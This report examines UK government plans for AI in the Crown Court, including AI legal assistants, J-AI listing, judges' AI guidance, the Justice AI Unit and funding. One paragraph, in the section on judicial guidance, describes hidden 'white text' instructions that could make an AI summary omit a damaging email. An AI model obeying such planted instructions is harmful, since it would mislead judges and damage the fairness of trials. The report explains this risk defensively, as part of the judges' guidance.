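At London Tech Week on 9 June 2026, Lammy announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court. They would help with routine casework, including research and case analysis. The ministry planned to develop them with "the UK's top legal experts and leading AI developers", but *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* did not name them. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) said the technology was "yet to be developed".

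It was also unclear who the assistants were for. The ministry's release mentioned legal professionals and staff, while New Law Journal also mentioned judges. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court* reported that officials compared the tools to digital paralegals, which would summarise documents, research precedents and manage files but play no part in judicial decisions. English criminal trials rely on each side looking for what the other has missed, but if the prosecution, defence and judge all work from summaries by the same model, they may all miss the same thing.

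Ministers believed the assistants could save thousands of hours of preparation, according to the same report. That is a modest amount for the whole Crown Court, since 5,000 hours spread over about 30,000 trials a year would be ten minutes a trial. Saving preparation time would shorten the queue only if it meant more trials were ready on their date or lawyers could take more cases.

The ministry promised to try the assistants in "highly controlled environments" before any court used them. These are different from the AI Growth Labs, which the government had launched the day before. The labs are an "advisory sandbox", in which companies test products while regulators explain how the existing rules apply. The four bodies involved are the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Legal Services Board. Taking part doesn't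 give a company regulatory approval or change the legal requirements, according to *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*.

The labs have little to do with the Crown Court so far. They are meant for legal technology companies, law firms and conveyancers, and *Legal innovation to be supercharged by new AI Growth project* gives the example of a tool that checks the paperwork for house sales. Applications were due to open later that summer. The four bodies do not include the judiciary or the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. The ministry's announcement of the assistants mentions the labs separately and doesn't promise to test the assistants there.

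In July the Judiciary of England and Wales listed work to "develop, test and implement" new AI tools as ongoing, but did not name the assistants. Sargeant's review that month classed an HMCTS case management tool for legal research as exploratory. That tool may or may not be related to the assistants.

### How a model leaves things out or makes them up

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, using patterns learned from a huge amount of writing. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a year, a court and a number, so a model can produce a convincing citation for a case that never happened. Researchers call this "hallucination", and it isn't limited to case law. Nation.Cymru reported that the Copilot error in the Maccabi Tel Aviv affair was a match against West Ham that had never taken place.

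Developers can reduce hallucination by connecting the model to a library of real documents. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the library for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Sargeant considers hallucination a structural feature of language models that such methods can reduce but never eliminate, so a court has to decide how much error it can accept for each task.

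An AI research tool also needs a good collection of judgments to search. Sargeant cites a comparison of 5,408 Administrative Court judgments from 2015 to 2020, of which only 55% were on BAILII, the main free website at the time, and the rest were available only by subscription. The National Archives now publishes many more judgments for free, but a tool without access to a commercial database could still miss an important case, or find a judgment without the later one that overruled it.

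Omissions have a different cause. A summary has to leave out most of the text, so the model must select what matters, and in a criminal case that depends on what the defence will argue. The lighting in the street is crucial if the defence is mistaken identity, but may hardly matter if it's self-defence. A model that summarises the statements before the defence has explained its case has no reliable basis for choosing which details to keep.

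Omissions are also harder to catch than invented citations. Software can look up every citation in a database and flag the ones that don't exist. To find a missing fact, someone usually has to read the original, so the summary saves little time. Omissions are probably the bigger danger for the Crown Court's case papers, although invented cases have had most of the publicity.

### Invented cases in the English courts

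In June 2025 the High Court dealt with two examples together. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man suing Haringey council had cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI to find them, but the judges did not accept the explanation. In the second, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had found them with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on that research without checking it.

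The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They warned that anyone who puts false material before a court risks contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, prosecution for perverting the course of justice. New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm's edge* (2026) quotes the courts' warning that generative AI tools "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". The judges were writing about freely available chatbots in mid-2025, and their warning is too sweeping for newer tools that search real case law and link to their sources. Lawyers using these tools still have to read the linked cases, because a real case cited for something it didn't decide is harder to spot than an invented one.

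Both were civil cases, but the problem has reached criminal work. In Law Gazette's *The lady chief justice says she expects ‘enormous opportunities’*, Andrew Thomas, vice-chair of the Criminal Bar Association, said that lawyers and judges in civil "and even criminal work" had got into trouble by relying on AI-drafted documents without checking them. The same article reported a more encouraging view from Baroness Carr, who hopes for "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". She told a House of Lords committee that judges had found AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers "more helpful".

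How people ask AI a legal question affects the answer. Legal Futures reports that Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 queries from over 1,000 people to a legal tool based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. About 70% gave no facts about the person's situation. Fewer than 4% had the facts, precision and structure that a lawyer would provide. Better models can ask for the missing facts, but a defendant without a lawyer may not know which ones matter.

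### What the tests have found

The closest official test of summarising comes from the Home Office, which published results in 2025 for two tools used in asylum cases. One summarised interview transcripts. Staff who had the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. But specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. As Sargeant points out, the Home Office didn't explain what those errors were or how serious they were. Even with those summaries removed, 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest.

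If 9% of summaries are faulty, a criminal case with ten witness statements has about a 60% chance of at least one faulty summary. Witness statements are often shorter than asylum interviews, so their failure rate might be lower. The test also shows that checking can work, since sampled asylum decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool. The 23-minute figure does not include the specialists' time.

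| Test | What the tool did | Time saved | Signs of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Summarised asylum interviews | 23 minutes a transcript | 9% of summaries removed before use |
| Home Office | Searched asylum policy | 37 minutes a case | 18% of queries did not get enough information |
| Citizens Advice | Drafted answers for advisers | About half the time needed to type a reply | About 20% of answers not good enough to pass on unrevised |
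| Department for Business and Trade | General office work with Copilot | 0.8 hours per research summary | 22% of respondents noticed an invented statement |

The policy search tool and Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, are the closest to legal research. Caddy's developers have not published how they decided that an answer was good enough. The Copilot figure is the weakest evidence on accuracy, because users can report only the errors they notice. The Copilot trial, in late 2024, also found no evidence that the time people said they had saved made the department more productive. One user who worked with legal texts said Copilot was less helpful there because "it's important that every word is right".

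All of these are early results, and models have improved a great deal since, so a tool built now would probably make fewer mistakes. That is a reason to test one on Crown Court papers, where none of these tools was tried, and to compare it with people doing the same task, since a tired lawyer reading 300 pages the night before a hearing also misses things. Sargeant found evidence that language models designed for law are more reliable on UK legal tasks than general-purpose ones, and that smaller models which don't generate text can also outperform general-purpose ones for some legal uses.

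Checking AI output takes people as well as time. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) raised "considerable concerns" about the skills and resources needed to do it. Anyone checking a summary of case papers has to understand criminal evidence, and people who do are already scarce.

### The Law Society's conditions

In June the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, repeated the society's February warning that technology could not replace "vital funding and additional court staff". He wanted both an evaluation of the Crown Court pilot and the wider effects of AI on the justice system to be made public.

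The ministry only partly answered the call for evaluation. It told the Law Gazette that it wanted the assistants running as soon as possible but that rigorous testing would take priority, Hyde reported. It couldn't yet confirm dates or partners. Its announcement promised clear standards for safe and ethical use but didn't commit to publishing the test results. Without those results, a defence lawyer couldn't know how often the assistant leaves out something important.

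Leveson had asked for much the same as the Law Society. He recommended evaluating the key reforms from the start, with a specialist team and a clear record of how things worked before the change. For a summarising tool, that would mean measuring how long staff now take to review case papers and counting what they miss. The ministry has little public evaluation to build on. Legal Futures counted only seven tools with any public evaluation data among the 45 AI tools in Sargeant's review, which covers civil, family and administrative justice.

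The February plan's new money for AI was tiny beside the increase in the courts settlement, so the plan doesn't support the fear that AI is replacing investment. That risk is more likely to come later, if ministers plan staffing around savings that nobody has measured. Thomas had the opposite worry, that enthusiasm for AI could lead the ministry to end up "blowing" its budget on technology, and he cited the troubled introduction of Common Platform.

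## What limits have judges set on the use of AI?

Judges in England and Wales accept AI as an assistant but not as a decision-maker. Their October 2026 position statement requires a judge to check and approve every AI output used in judicial work. This safeguard depends on how well the outputs are checked, and in July Sargeant found no UK evaluation that measured how well people do this.

### What a minister can and can't order

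The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 requires ministers to uphold judicial independence and forbids them to use any special access to judges to influence particular decisions. A justice secretary can therefore buy a listing tool, or ask Parliament to change who gets a jury, but can't phone a judge to have a trial brought forward. In *Courts*, a written answer, Sackman (2025) accepted that judges are constitutionally independent and have their own policies on AI.

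Baroness Carr has said that listing "will remain a judicial function". J-AI can therefore offer forecasts, but a judge remains responsible for deciding when a case is heard.

The July 2026 response to Leveson from the Judiciary of England and Wales contains little about AI apart from its use in listing cases. By convention, judges don't comment on government policy, so they replied only to recommendations that concerned their own responsibilities. A short annex records that the criminal justice agencies had shared their plans for AI and collected their existing rules. The agencies had also agreed on the need for strong guardrails, transparency requirements and strict handling of confidential data, but the annex gives no details of these.

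Judges can refuse a tool more easily than get one, because the ministry pays for their technology and HMCTS runs much of it. They also depend on outside suppliers. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?* summarises a November 2026 report on the family courts by Natalie Byrom, who argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology companies by default. Her concern also applies to criminal judges, who have the same Microsoft chatbot as family judges.

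### Copilot and the guidance for individual judges

That chatbot is Copilot Chat, which judges have had since April 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* described it as a private tool. Anything judges enter while logged in to eJudiciary, their own computer platform, should stay confidential. Sackman told Parliament that this secure version had been through a data protection assessment.

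Senior judges first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and updated it twice in 2025. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), also covers clerks, legal advisers and other support staff. Judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. They must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world and watch for bias in its answers.

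The strictest rule is that judges "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who follows it can use an AI summary mainly to find a passage again or recall the case a month later. The larger time savings that ministers hope for would require judges to skip some of the reading, which the rule forbids.

The guidance also warns about "white text", instructions hidden in a document in white letters on a white background, where an AI tool can read them but a person can't see them. A dishonest party could use them to make a summary leave out a damaging email, for instance. A judge who read the whole document wouldn't see the instruction, but might notice that the email was missing from the summary.

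The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises against using AI for legal research, except as a reminder of law the judge already knows. Yet the AI assistants that Lammy announced in June for the Crown Court are meant to do legal research. They could be compatible with the advice if they linked every answer to a reliable source, because the judges mainly object to new information that they can't verify independently.

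### The October 2026 position statement

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October. The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose, test and introduce AI tools, including those at HMCTS and the ministry. The earlier guidance, which is for judges deciding whether to use a tool, remains in force.

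| Task | Judges' position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emails, memos and other administration | Potentially useful; piloted |
| Summarising documents | Potentially useful if checked; piloted |
| Transcription, redaction and plain-language versions | Piloted |
| Building chronologies and analysing documents | Piloted |
| Legal research | Not recommended for finding unfamiliar law |
| Legal analysis | Not recommended; public chatbots are unconvincing at it |
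| Assessing evidence or exercising discretion in the judge's place | Forbidden |
| Deciding the outcome of a case | Forbidden |

The pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much checking they needed, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Neither that report nor the one in Scottish Legal News mentions an error rate.

Judges may use only approved AI tools, which must keep their data in the UK, protect it to the standard expected for large organisations, and have no access to the web. Blocking web access reduces the risk that a tool will leak data or rely on an unreliable page, but it also means the tool can't look up a recent Court of Appeal decision unless someone has added it to the tool's library.

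A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will examine the legal, ethical, security and other risks of each new tool or use before it can go ahead. This probably gives judges an effective veto over tools for judicial work. The Judicial College will run training sessions for judges and provide recorded material. The judges will revise their approach as the technology changes or the pilots reveal new problems.

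The line between analysing documents and assessing evidence will be hard to draw. Suppose three witnesses put the start of a fight at 10.00, 10.15 and 10.30. If AI produces a chronology that gives only 10.15, it has in effect selected which witness to believe. Listing all three times, with a link to each statement, leaves that decision to the judge.

Judges in Quebec have set stricter limits. The province's courts adopted joint guidelines after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited non-existent cases (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). Judges there may use AI to polish or translate their own text, do administrative work and find information in a chosen set of sources, but not to analyse facts or draft reasons. Some of the document analysis that English judges have piloted might therefore break Quebec's rules, though Quebec's judges also have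 no secure, approved tool.

J-AI's forecasts are harder to verify than a summary, which a judge can compare with the original document. If J-AI forecasts that a trial will last three days, a judge can't confirm this until the trial is over. Beforehand, the judge can only check the facts behind the forecast, such as the number of witnesses, and consider how often similar forecasts have been right. The requirement to verify every output will have little effect on listing unless HMCTS gives judges a record of how accurate past forecasts were.

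### The laws that apply anyway

Roe noted in *Justice by AI?* (February 2026) that the legal framework for the English courts has relatively little specific guidance on AI. Most of the binding law is older and more general.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 brought into UK law, guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Each side must normally be able to answer the material that the court relies on. If an AI summary adds an allegation that isn't in the evidence and the judge acts on it, the defendant has had no chance to respond. Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, so a four-year wait for trial is a fairness problem too, and a good scheduling tool might shorten it.

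Judges must also give reasons, so that the losing side knows why it lost and an appeal court can check the decision. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, but a Crown Court judge must explain the sentence in open court in ordinary language. This helps guard against AI errors. If an AI summary wrongly records that the defendant broke an earlier court order and the judge mentions it when passing sentence, the defence lawyer can correct the mistake immediately.

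Data protection law has safeguards for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", a test set out in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. People can contest such a decision and ask for a human to reconsider it. A judge who considers a forecast and then chooses a date is clearly involved, but a listing officer who accepts every suggestion without checking it may not be, even if the officer's name is on the decision.

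The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by doing too little to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The ministry and HMCTS have the same duty when they develop or buy tools. But the duty doesn't apply to judicial functions, or to staff carrying them out on a judge's instructions.

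The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, likewise has no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Treating listing as a judicial function protects it from ministers, but probably also removes two of the usual outside checks on software that affects people's lives. This makes it more important to test J-AI for bias before judges use it, when the equality duty clearly applies.

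### Is it enough that a human decides?

People often trust a machine's advice when they shouldn't, and expertise only partly protects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced doctors rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the supplied rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

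Judges preparing for a hearing do different work from radiologists reading scans in an experiment. There is less evidence about legal work, but it supports the same conclusion. Sargeant describes a study in which AI help raised the scores of the weakest American law students by about 45 percentile points and lowered those of the strongest by about 20. The students used GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen 200 good summaries may check the next one less carefully.

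The case for trusting judges is still serious. They spend their careers hearing lawyers give selective accounts of the same events, and know that a confident summary can be wrong. They already use notes from clerks and assistants without handing over the decision. Some are also enthusiastic about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expected it to be used in every aspect of judges' and lawyers' work. He was then Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, and Birss was due to succeed him in November.

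The order of work also matters. Birss finishes a judgment before asking the secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. Judges who use AI to anonymise a judgment also write it first, then accept or reject the tool's suggestions, as he explained in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). In both cases the judge has formed a view before seeing any output, whereas a judge who starts with an AI summary of the evidence has nothing to compare it with.

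Having judges decide first doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In Shenzhen, China, judges make an initial decision and a language model then drafts the reasoning. Sargeant reports that researchers there found the drafts could selectively support the judge's first view. Writing reasons can show judges that they are wrong, and this is less likely to happen when a tool always produces a convincing argument.

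The design of the tool may help as much as the judge's training. In an experiment with 206 American law students, AI that highlighted relevant passages cut the time they needed by 30% without lowering the measured quality of their work. AI summaries had no effect on time or quality. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, which also fits the judges' rule about reading the papers. The result may not hold for judges with much larger case files, but it is a good reason to test highlighting alongside summaries.

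Asking users whether they rely too much on a tool is a weak test. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, none of the interviewed staff who had used the summaries thought the summaries had affected their decisions, but the Home Office accepted that this was only self-reported. HMCTS could instead put deliberate errors into practice summaries and measure what share judges and court staff catch under normal time pressure. Requiring a human to decide would be a strong safeguard if they caught nine in ten errors, but if they caught only half, the requirement would mostly determine who is blamed for mistakes.

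The safeguard is probably adequate when lawyers on both sides can point out mistakes and the judge has time to read the papers. It is much weaker when a listing officer is busy or a judge has a morning of short hearings.

### If a summary misleads the court

An error is easiest to correct before the decision, when a lawyer can point the judge to the right page. Judges can change most case management directions later. If the error affected a Crown Court sentence, the court can alter the sentence within 56 days, and after that the defendant can seek permission to appeal.

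A defendant appealing against a Crown Court conviction must show that the conviction is unsafe. If the judge had read a faulty summary, the defence would have to show that the error affected the trial, for example by leading to a ruling that kept out important evidence. If the judge's reasons contain the error, the appeal can proceed like any other, and it hardly matters whether a machine or a clerk made the mistake.

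Mistakes in listing cases are harder to challenge. The High Court generally can't review decisions about how the Crown Court conducts a jury trial, which probably include the choice of trial date. A defendant or witness whose case J-AI wrongly marked as doubtful would have to ask the judge to reconsider, but few people would know that J-AI had made a forecast.

### Do the parties know?

People may not be told when a judge has used AI in their case. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The October statement doesn't appear to have changed that. The tax tribunal judge who disclosed using Copilot in 2025 went further than the guidance required.

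Lawyers who use AI responsibly don't normally have to mention it, but judges may ask them to confirm that they have checked their sources. If someone without a lawyer appears to have used a chatbot, the judge can ask what they did to check its answers. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

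Treating judges differently makes some sense. A witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, so it matters if software chose the words. Judges have never had to disclose their clerks' notes, and they are responsible for the final reasons. This argument works well when a chatbot checks a finished judgment for inconsistencies, but less well when a judge reads an AI summary before deciding what the evidence means, because the parties may be the only people able to spot what the summary left out.

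Ministers have described the arrangements as more open than they are. Levitt (2025), in *Courts*, told the House of Lords that the judges' approach was designed to make their use of AI "safe, transparent" and fair. Judges are open about their general policy on AI, but disclosing its use in an individual case is mostly voluntary. People in the tribunal experiment thought a hearing much less fair once they knew that AI had summarised the papers, but without disclosure, the people best placed to find a mistake don't know to look for one. The court could keep each summary in the case file, with the tool's name and a list of the documents it used, and let both sides see it before the hearing.

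## Who builds the tools, and what is the Justice AI academy?

The Ministry of Justice builds some of its AI tools and buys others. Its own engineers developed Justice Transcribe, HMCTS is running the listing pilots, and the Copilot chatbot comes from Microsoft. In February Lammy promised more money for the in-house team and a closer relationship with Microsoft. He also spoke of "launching" a Justice AI academy and fellowship, but both already existed.

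### The Justice AI Unit

The ministry set up the Justice AI Unit in late 2024. Its director, Dan James, had worked on the government's pandemic response, testing whether sewage samples could predict demand for hospital beds. James wrote in *Welcome to the Justice AI Unit blog* that the project succeeded because scientists, engineers and policymakers worked directly with the people who would use the results. He wanted the new unit to work the same way.

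The unit grew from one person to about 40 in roughly 18 months, according to ZenML's *Forward-Deployed AI Engineering in UK Government Justice System* (2026), a summary of a talk by the unit's staff. The summary traces the unit's origin to prisoners being released by mistake, partly because courts, prisons and probation used different identification numbers for the same person. James's June 2025 account mentions only the government's wider ambition to use AI in public services. Mistaken releases became a national scandal that autumn, so the connection may be partly hindsight.

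In November 2025 the unit announced its first three "forward deployed engineers", who would work alongside staff in prisons, probation offices and courts. They watch people work, then build and test software with them. In *Announcing the first UK government Forward Deployed Engineers*, James and Lhuillier gave the example of a probation officer who uses 15 systems to write one report. An engineer in head office might never notice this. According to ZenML, engineers spend two or three days a week on site and try new features on a few users first, so they can quickly drop the ones that don't help. Some prisons have no Wi-Fi, so the software has to work offline.

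Software built this way is more likely to suit its users, and it can spread fast. Two engineers did most of the work on one probation tool, which reached every probation office in England and Wales within a few months of its first version. But once everyone has a tool, as happened with Justice Transcribe, it is no longer possible to compare people who use it with people who don't have it. The unit's staff said that their 40 people do work that would normally take 300. They were recruiting at the time, and ZenML points out that the talk included no figures for time saved or errors avoided.

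The method is harder to use in court because a bad forecast from a listing tool could cause somebody to lose a trial date, whereas a prison officer can try a half-finished tool for a week and give it up. HMCTS has its own checks for AI in courts and leads the work on listing. It spent 12 weeks studying the problem, with advice from judges and listing officers, before the pilots began. The pilots were still under way at selected criminal courts in September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's progress report.

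### The July 2025 action plan

The unit co-ordinates the Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025), published seven months before Lammy's speech. The plan covers courts, prisons and probation for three years from April 2025, "subject to funding". Its priorities are better data and equipment, wider use of AI, and recruitment and training. In *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice*, Hasford (2025) described using ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, to help write the plan.

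Much of the AI in Lammy's speech was already in the plan, including transcription for probation officers and immigration judges. The ministry also said there that it would explore AI for listing, six months before Leveson recommended it. Its example was software that schedules surgical teams, which is the best clue to the NHS technology Lammy mentioned.

Under its "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method, the ministry looks for promising tools, tests them on a small scale, then expands the ones that work. It promised to choose measures of success, including accuracy and time saved, at the start of each project, and to publish algorithmic transparency records.

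The Ministry of Justice has been slow to produce the records. Among the case studies in its September 2026 progress report, eight tools had a record in progress and none had a finished one. Four of the eight, including Justice Transcribe, were already past the pilot stage. A missing record makes it harder for outsiders to check how the ministry tested a tool, but it doesn't mean the tool is unsafe.

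### The extra £12 million

Lammy said the £12 million for 2026/27 would "expand our AI capabilities" and give staff access to AI. He gave no breakdown and didn't say whether the money was part of the £2.785 billion settlement for courts and tribunals. The courts' share is probably well below £12 million, since the unit also works in prisons and probation.

The money could make a big difference to a small team. If each of the unit's 40 people costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, the whole team costs £4 million a year. But £12 million spread across the ministry's 95,000 staff is about £126 each, which is too little to re-equip the courts.

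It also does not seem to cover a national rollout of J-AI. When an MP asked what that would cost, Sackman replied in March that the ministry had not published a single estimate for AI across HMCTS. Any wider use of a tool would need its own business case.

The Ministry of Justice had argued in the action plan that AI "is not a one-off investment", because somebody has to monitor, retrain and improve the models. It warned that without funding over several years, tools might never get beyond the pilot stage. Yet Lammy announced one year of AI funding on the same day he gave the courts a three-year settlement.

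### The academy and the fellowship

Lammy described the Justice AI academy as a way to bring in new people, and the ministry's documents support this. In the action plan, it is an internship programme for graduates, who can apply for permanent jobs afterwards if there are any. Some accounts instead describe it as training for court and justice staff.

The Ministry of Justice advertised four six-month internships in London at a salary of £40,014 to £42,859 a year. Pay for all four would total a little over £80,000. Applicants needed a degree in AI, computer science, mathematics or a similar subject, and had to be able to program in Python. Applications closed on 17 September 2025, and interviews were due in early October. The ministry promised each intern a mentor, a learning plan and a project, but the advert did not describe a common curriculum. Example projects included work on Justice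 Transcribe and on models for assessing offenders' risk.

The academy is also open to people who aren't programmers. A later advert, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice AI Academy Creative Intern*, was for a student or recent graduate to make videos, photographs and written material about the unit's work. The pay was the same, and the intern could work part-time while studying.

The fellowship is for senior AI specialists and people with experience of changing how organisations work. The ministry modelled it on a similar scheme at 10 Downing Street and had launched it by June 2025. Hasford was an AI fellow by that August. The number of fellows, how to apply and most other details do not appear to be public.

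Two other schemes have confusingly similar names. *MoJ AI evidence fellowship* (2026), from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, describes a placement to develop AI that helps the ministry draw together research evidence. The AI Accelerator retrains civil servants from across government for technical jobs, and 49 people graduated in its first year, according to *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026).

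The ministry trains its own staff separately. Brecknell (2026) reported in *We are able to tackle problems creatively and quickly* that by March 2026 more than 5,000 staff had attended workshops on using AI, and over 80 senior officials were acting as "AI champions". This training may matter more to the courts than the academy does, because four interns can do little for the 36% of ministry staff who, according to the action plan, said they weren't confident with digital tools.

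### Microsoft and Copilot

All the ministry's staff have Copilot Chat, as judges do. Some also have Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Richards (2026) told Parliament in *Ministry of Justice* that officials used AI in policy work to brainstorm, clarify drafts and find public information.

In July 2025 the ministry said its AI assistants were saving staff around 30 minutes a day on average. In a trial across government in late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 officials, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. James's unit took part in that trial.

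Both figures are weak evidence of what the courts would gain. In the government-wide trial, people estimated their own time savings, and it is hard to know how long an email would have taken without help. The Department for Business and Trade's Copilot trial found no sign of higher productivity. The ministry says it is still evaluating Copilot and ChatGPT, but its September progress report includes no results.

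Besides selling licences, Microsoft has engineers working with the Justice AI Unit at the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates suspected misuse of powers of attorney. One tool, now in a live pilot, sorts financial transactions into categories to give investigators a clearer starting point. The progress report doesn't name Microsoft as the developer of any court tool. But when the Ministry of Justice advertised for someone to lead the unit's engineering, it asked for good practice "particularly in Azure", Microsoft's cloud computing service. Some of the tools that the ministry calls its own may therefore run on Microsoft's computers.

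Relying on one company makes it easier to connect systems and train staff, but also makes it expensive to switch if the company raises its prices or drops a product. The ministry's principle of "build or buy once, use many times" saves money but increases this risk. ChatGPT Enterprise gives the ministry a second supplier, but not a fully independent one, because Copilot was built on OpenAI's models.

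The ministry has some protection because it plans to run short pilots before signing longer contracts, and expects suppliers to give it "appropriate access" to their models. It also writes some of its own software and lets anyone use it. Splink, for example, links records about the same person across different databases, and the ministry is using it to give each offender a single identity across the justice system.

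Court data also raises privacy concerns, because case files hold medical records, private messages and the names of victims. Keeping the data in the UK, as the judges require for their own tools, doesn't fully protect it, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

The ministry also wants to release "high-value" justice data through a planned National Data Library, partly to attract businesses. The data could help British companies build better legal tools. But companies would value detailed records most, and those are the hardest to make anonymous.

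### Start-ups and LawtechUK

Lammy promised to pilot products from UK start-ups but named none. The unit had already worked with two, Taught by Humans and Pair. Taught by Humans won a three-month contract to develop and pilot an AI learning platform after an event where officials described their problems and small companies proposed solutions. A short contract limits the ministry's losses if a product fails, but a small company may struggle to survive on three months' work.

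An example in the action plan is closer to the causes of court delay. Barristers defending a client at the Old Bailey used software from Luminance, a British company, to review 10,000 documents. They estimated that it saved £50,000 and four weeks, though this was only one case. The barristers chose the software themselves, which suggests that some of the time AI saves in criminal cases may come from tools the ministry neither builds nor buys.

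LawtechUK is a ministry-funded programme that offers legal technology companies mentoring and introductions to investors. It doesn't supply the courts. Legal Futures reported that the ministry had given it £7.5 million since 2019, so the £1.5 million a year that Lammy promised for the next three years is modestly more than its average annual funding so far. Two companies, CodeBase and Legal Geek, have run it since 2023, and the ministry planned to invite bids for the next contract later in 2026.

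The ministry counts 315 legal technology ventures founded in the UK and says LawtechUK has helped support most of them. The ventures attracted almost £189 million of investment in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Investors were putting money into AI companies of all kinds that year, so LawtechUK can account for only part of the rise. These companies mostly sell to law firms and their clients, so any effect on the Crown Court backlog would be indirect.

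### The last attempt to modernise the courts

HMCTS has tried to modernise the courts with technology before. It began its reform programme in 2016 and planned to finish in four years, but the programme didn't close until March 2025. The budget rose from about £1.2 billion in 2018 to £1.3 billion in 2023, even though HMCTS cut back what it planned to deliver. In June 2023 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that HMCTS had spent most of the money and completed only 24 of 44 projects.

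Auditors found that Common Platform, which was part of the programme, had done harm, and this shows the risk of introducing software before it is ready for busy courts. Digital services for civil claims did better. Lammy said that people had issued more than a million claims through them and that cases got through the early stages three times faster. But HMCTS still processed over eight million paper forms in the year the programme closed.

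The Justice AI Unit's small pilots avoid one of the programme's main risks, because the ministry can drop a failed tool before spending much on it. Pilots won't help as much with J-AI, because a national listing tool would need reliable data from every Crown Court centre. Justice Transcribe needs only a recording of one conversation, so an officer can use it even if the office next door doesn't.

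## What came of blitz courts, bus lanes for prison vans and the other measures without AI?

Several of the February measures needed no AI, and most of them moved faster than J-AI. London's blitz courts were due to start in April 2026, and new guidance on video hearings followed in July. In October the ministry funded case co-ordinators and announced two video pilots. But by early December the ministry didn't appear to have published any figures for the court time these measures had saved.

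### How a blitz court works

A blitz court hears many cases of the same type over a short period. It suits short cases that would otherwise wait years behind more serious ones. Some Londoners accused of assaulting police officers, paramedics or other emergency workers had trial dates as late as 2030, according to LCCSA's *Assault emergency worker Pilot Scheme* (2026), a notice from an association of London defence solicitors.

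An early trial date gives defendants much less reason to put off a guilty plea, especially if the main witness is a police officer, who is unlikely to drop out. Grouping similar cases also means the judge and prosecutor deal with the same law and sentencing guidelines all week. If one defendant pleads guilty on the morning of the trial, the court can start the next case with less preparation because it is short and similar.

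A blitz can finish many more cases when defendants plead guilty. Suppose a trial takes two days and a guilty plea, including sentencing, takes a tenth of a day. In 500 days, a court could finish 250 cases if every defendant went to trial, but about 475 if half pleaded guilty. Some of those defendants would have pleaded guilty eventually anyway, so part of the benefit is that their cases leave the backlog years sooner.

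There is little evidence on how well earlier blitzes worked. Greater Manchester had a "Trial Blitz", and in early 2025 the Bar Council wanted the government to explore similar schemes elsewhere. When an MP asked how effective such blitzes were, Sackman (2025), in *Crown Court*, replied only that they "can be effective short-term measures" where appropriate. In March 2026 she said that earlier trials had shown "positive results", but she gave no numbers.

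### The London blitz

London had more than 2,000 cases of assault on emergency workers in the year before the speech, according to New Law Journal's *Fast lanes, J-AI & strategic listing to speed up justice* (2026). The blitz can't cover all of them, because it includes only cases already in the Crown Court, and magistrates can deal with this offence themselves. It also covers some much more serious charges, such as causing grievous bodily harm with intent, if the victim was an emergency worker.

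HMCTS set aside two courtrooms at the Central Criminal Court (the Old Bailey), one for north London cases and one for south London. Sackman told Parliament that this first blitz would have 500 sitting days. That is 250 days for each courtroom, or about a year of normal sittings, though ministers describe the blitz as a short burst. The 500 days are less than 0.5% of the days the Crown Court sits in a year, and even 475 completed cases would be only about 0.6% of the national backlog.

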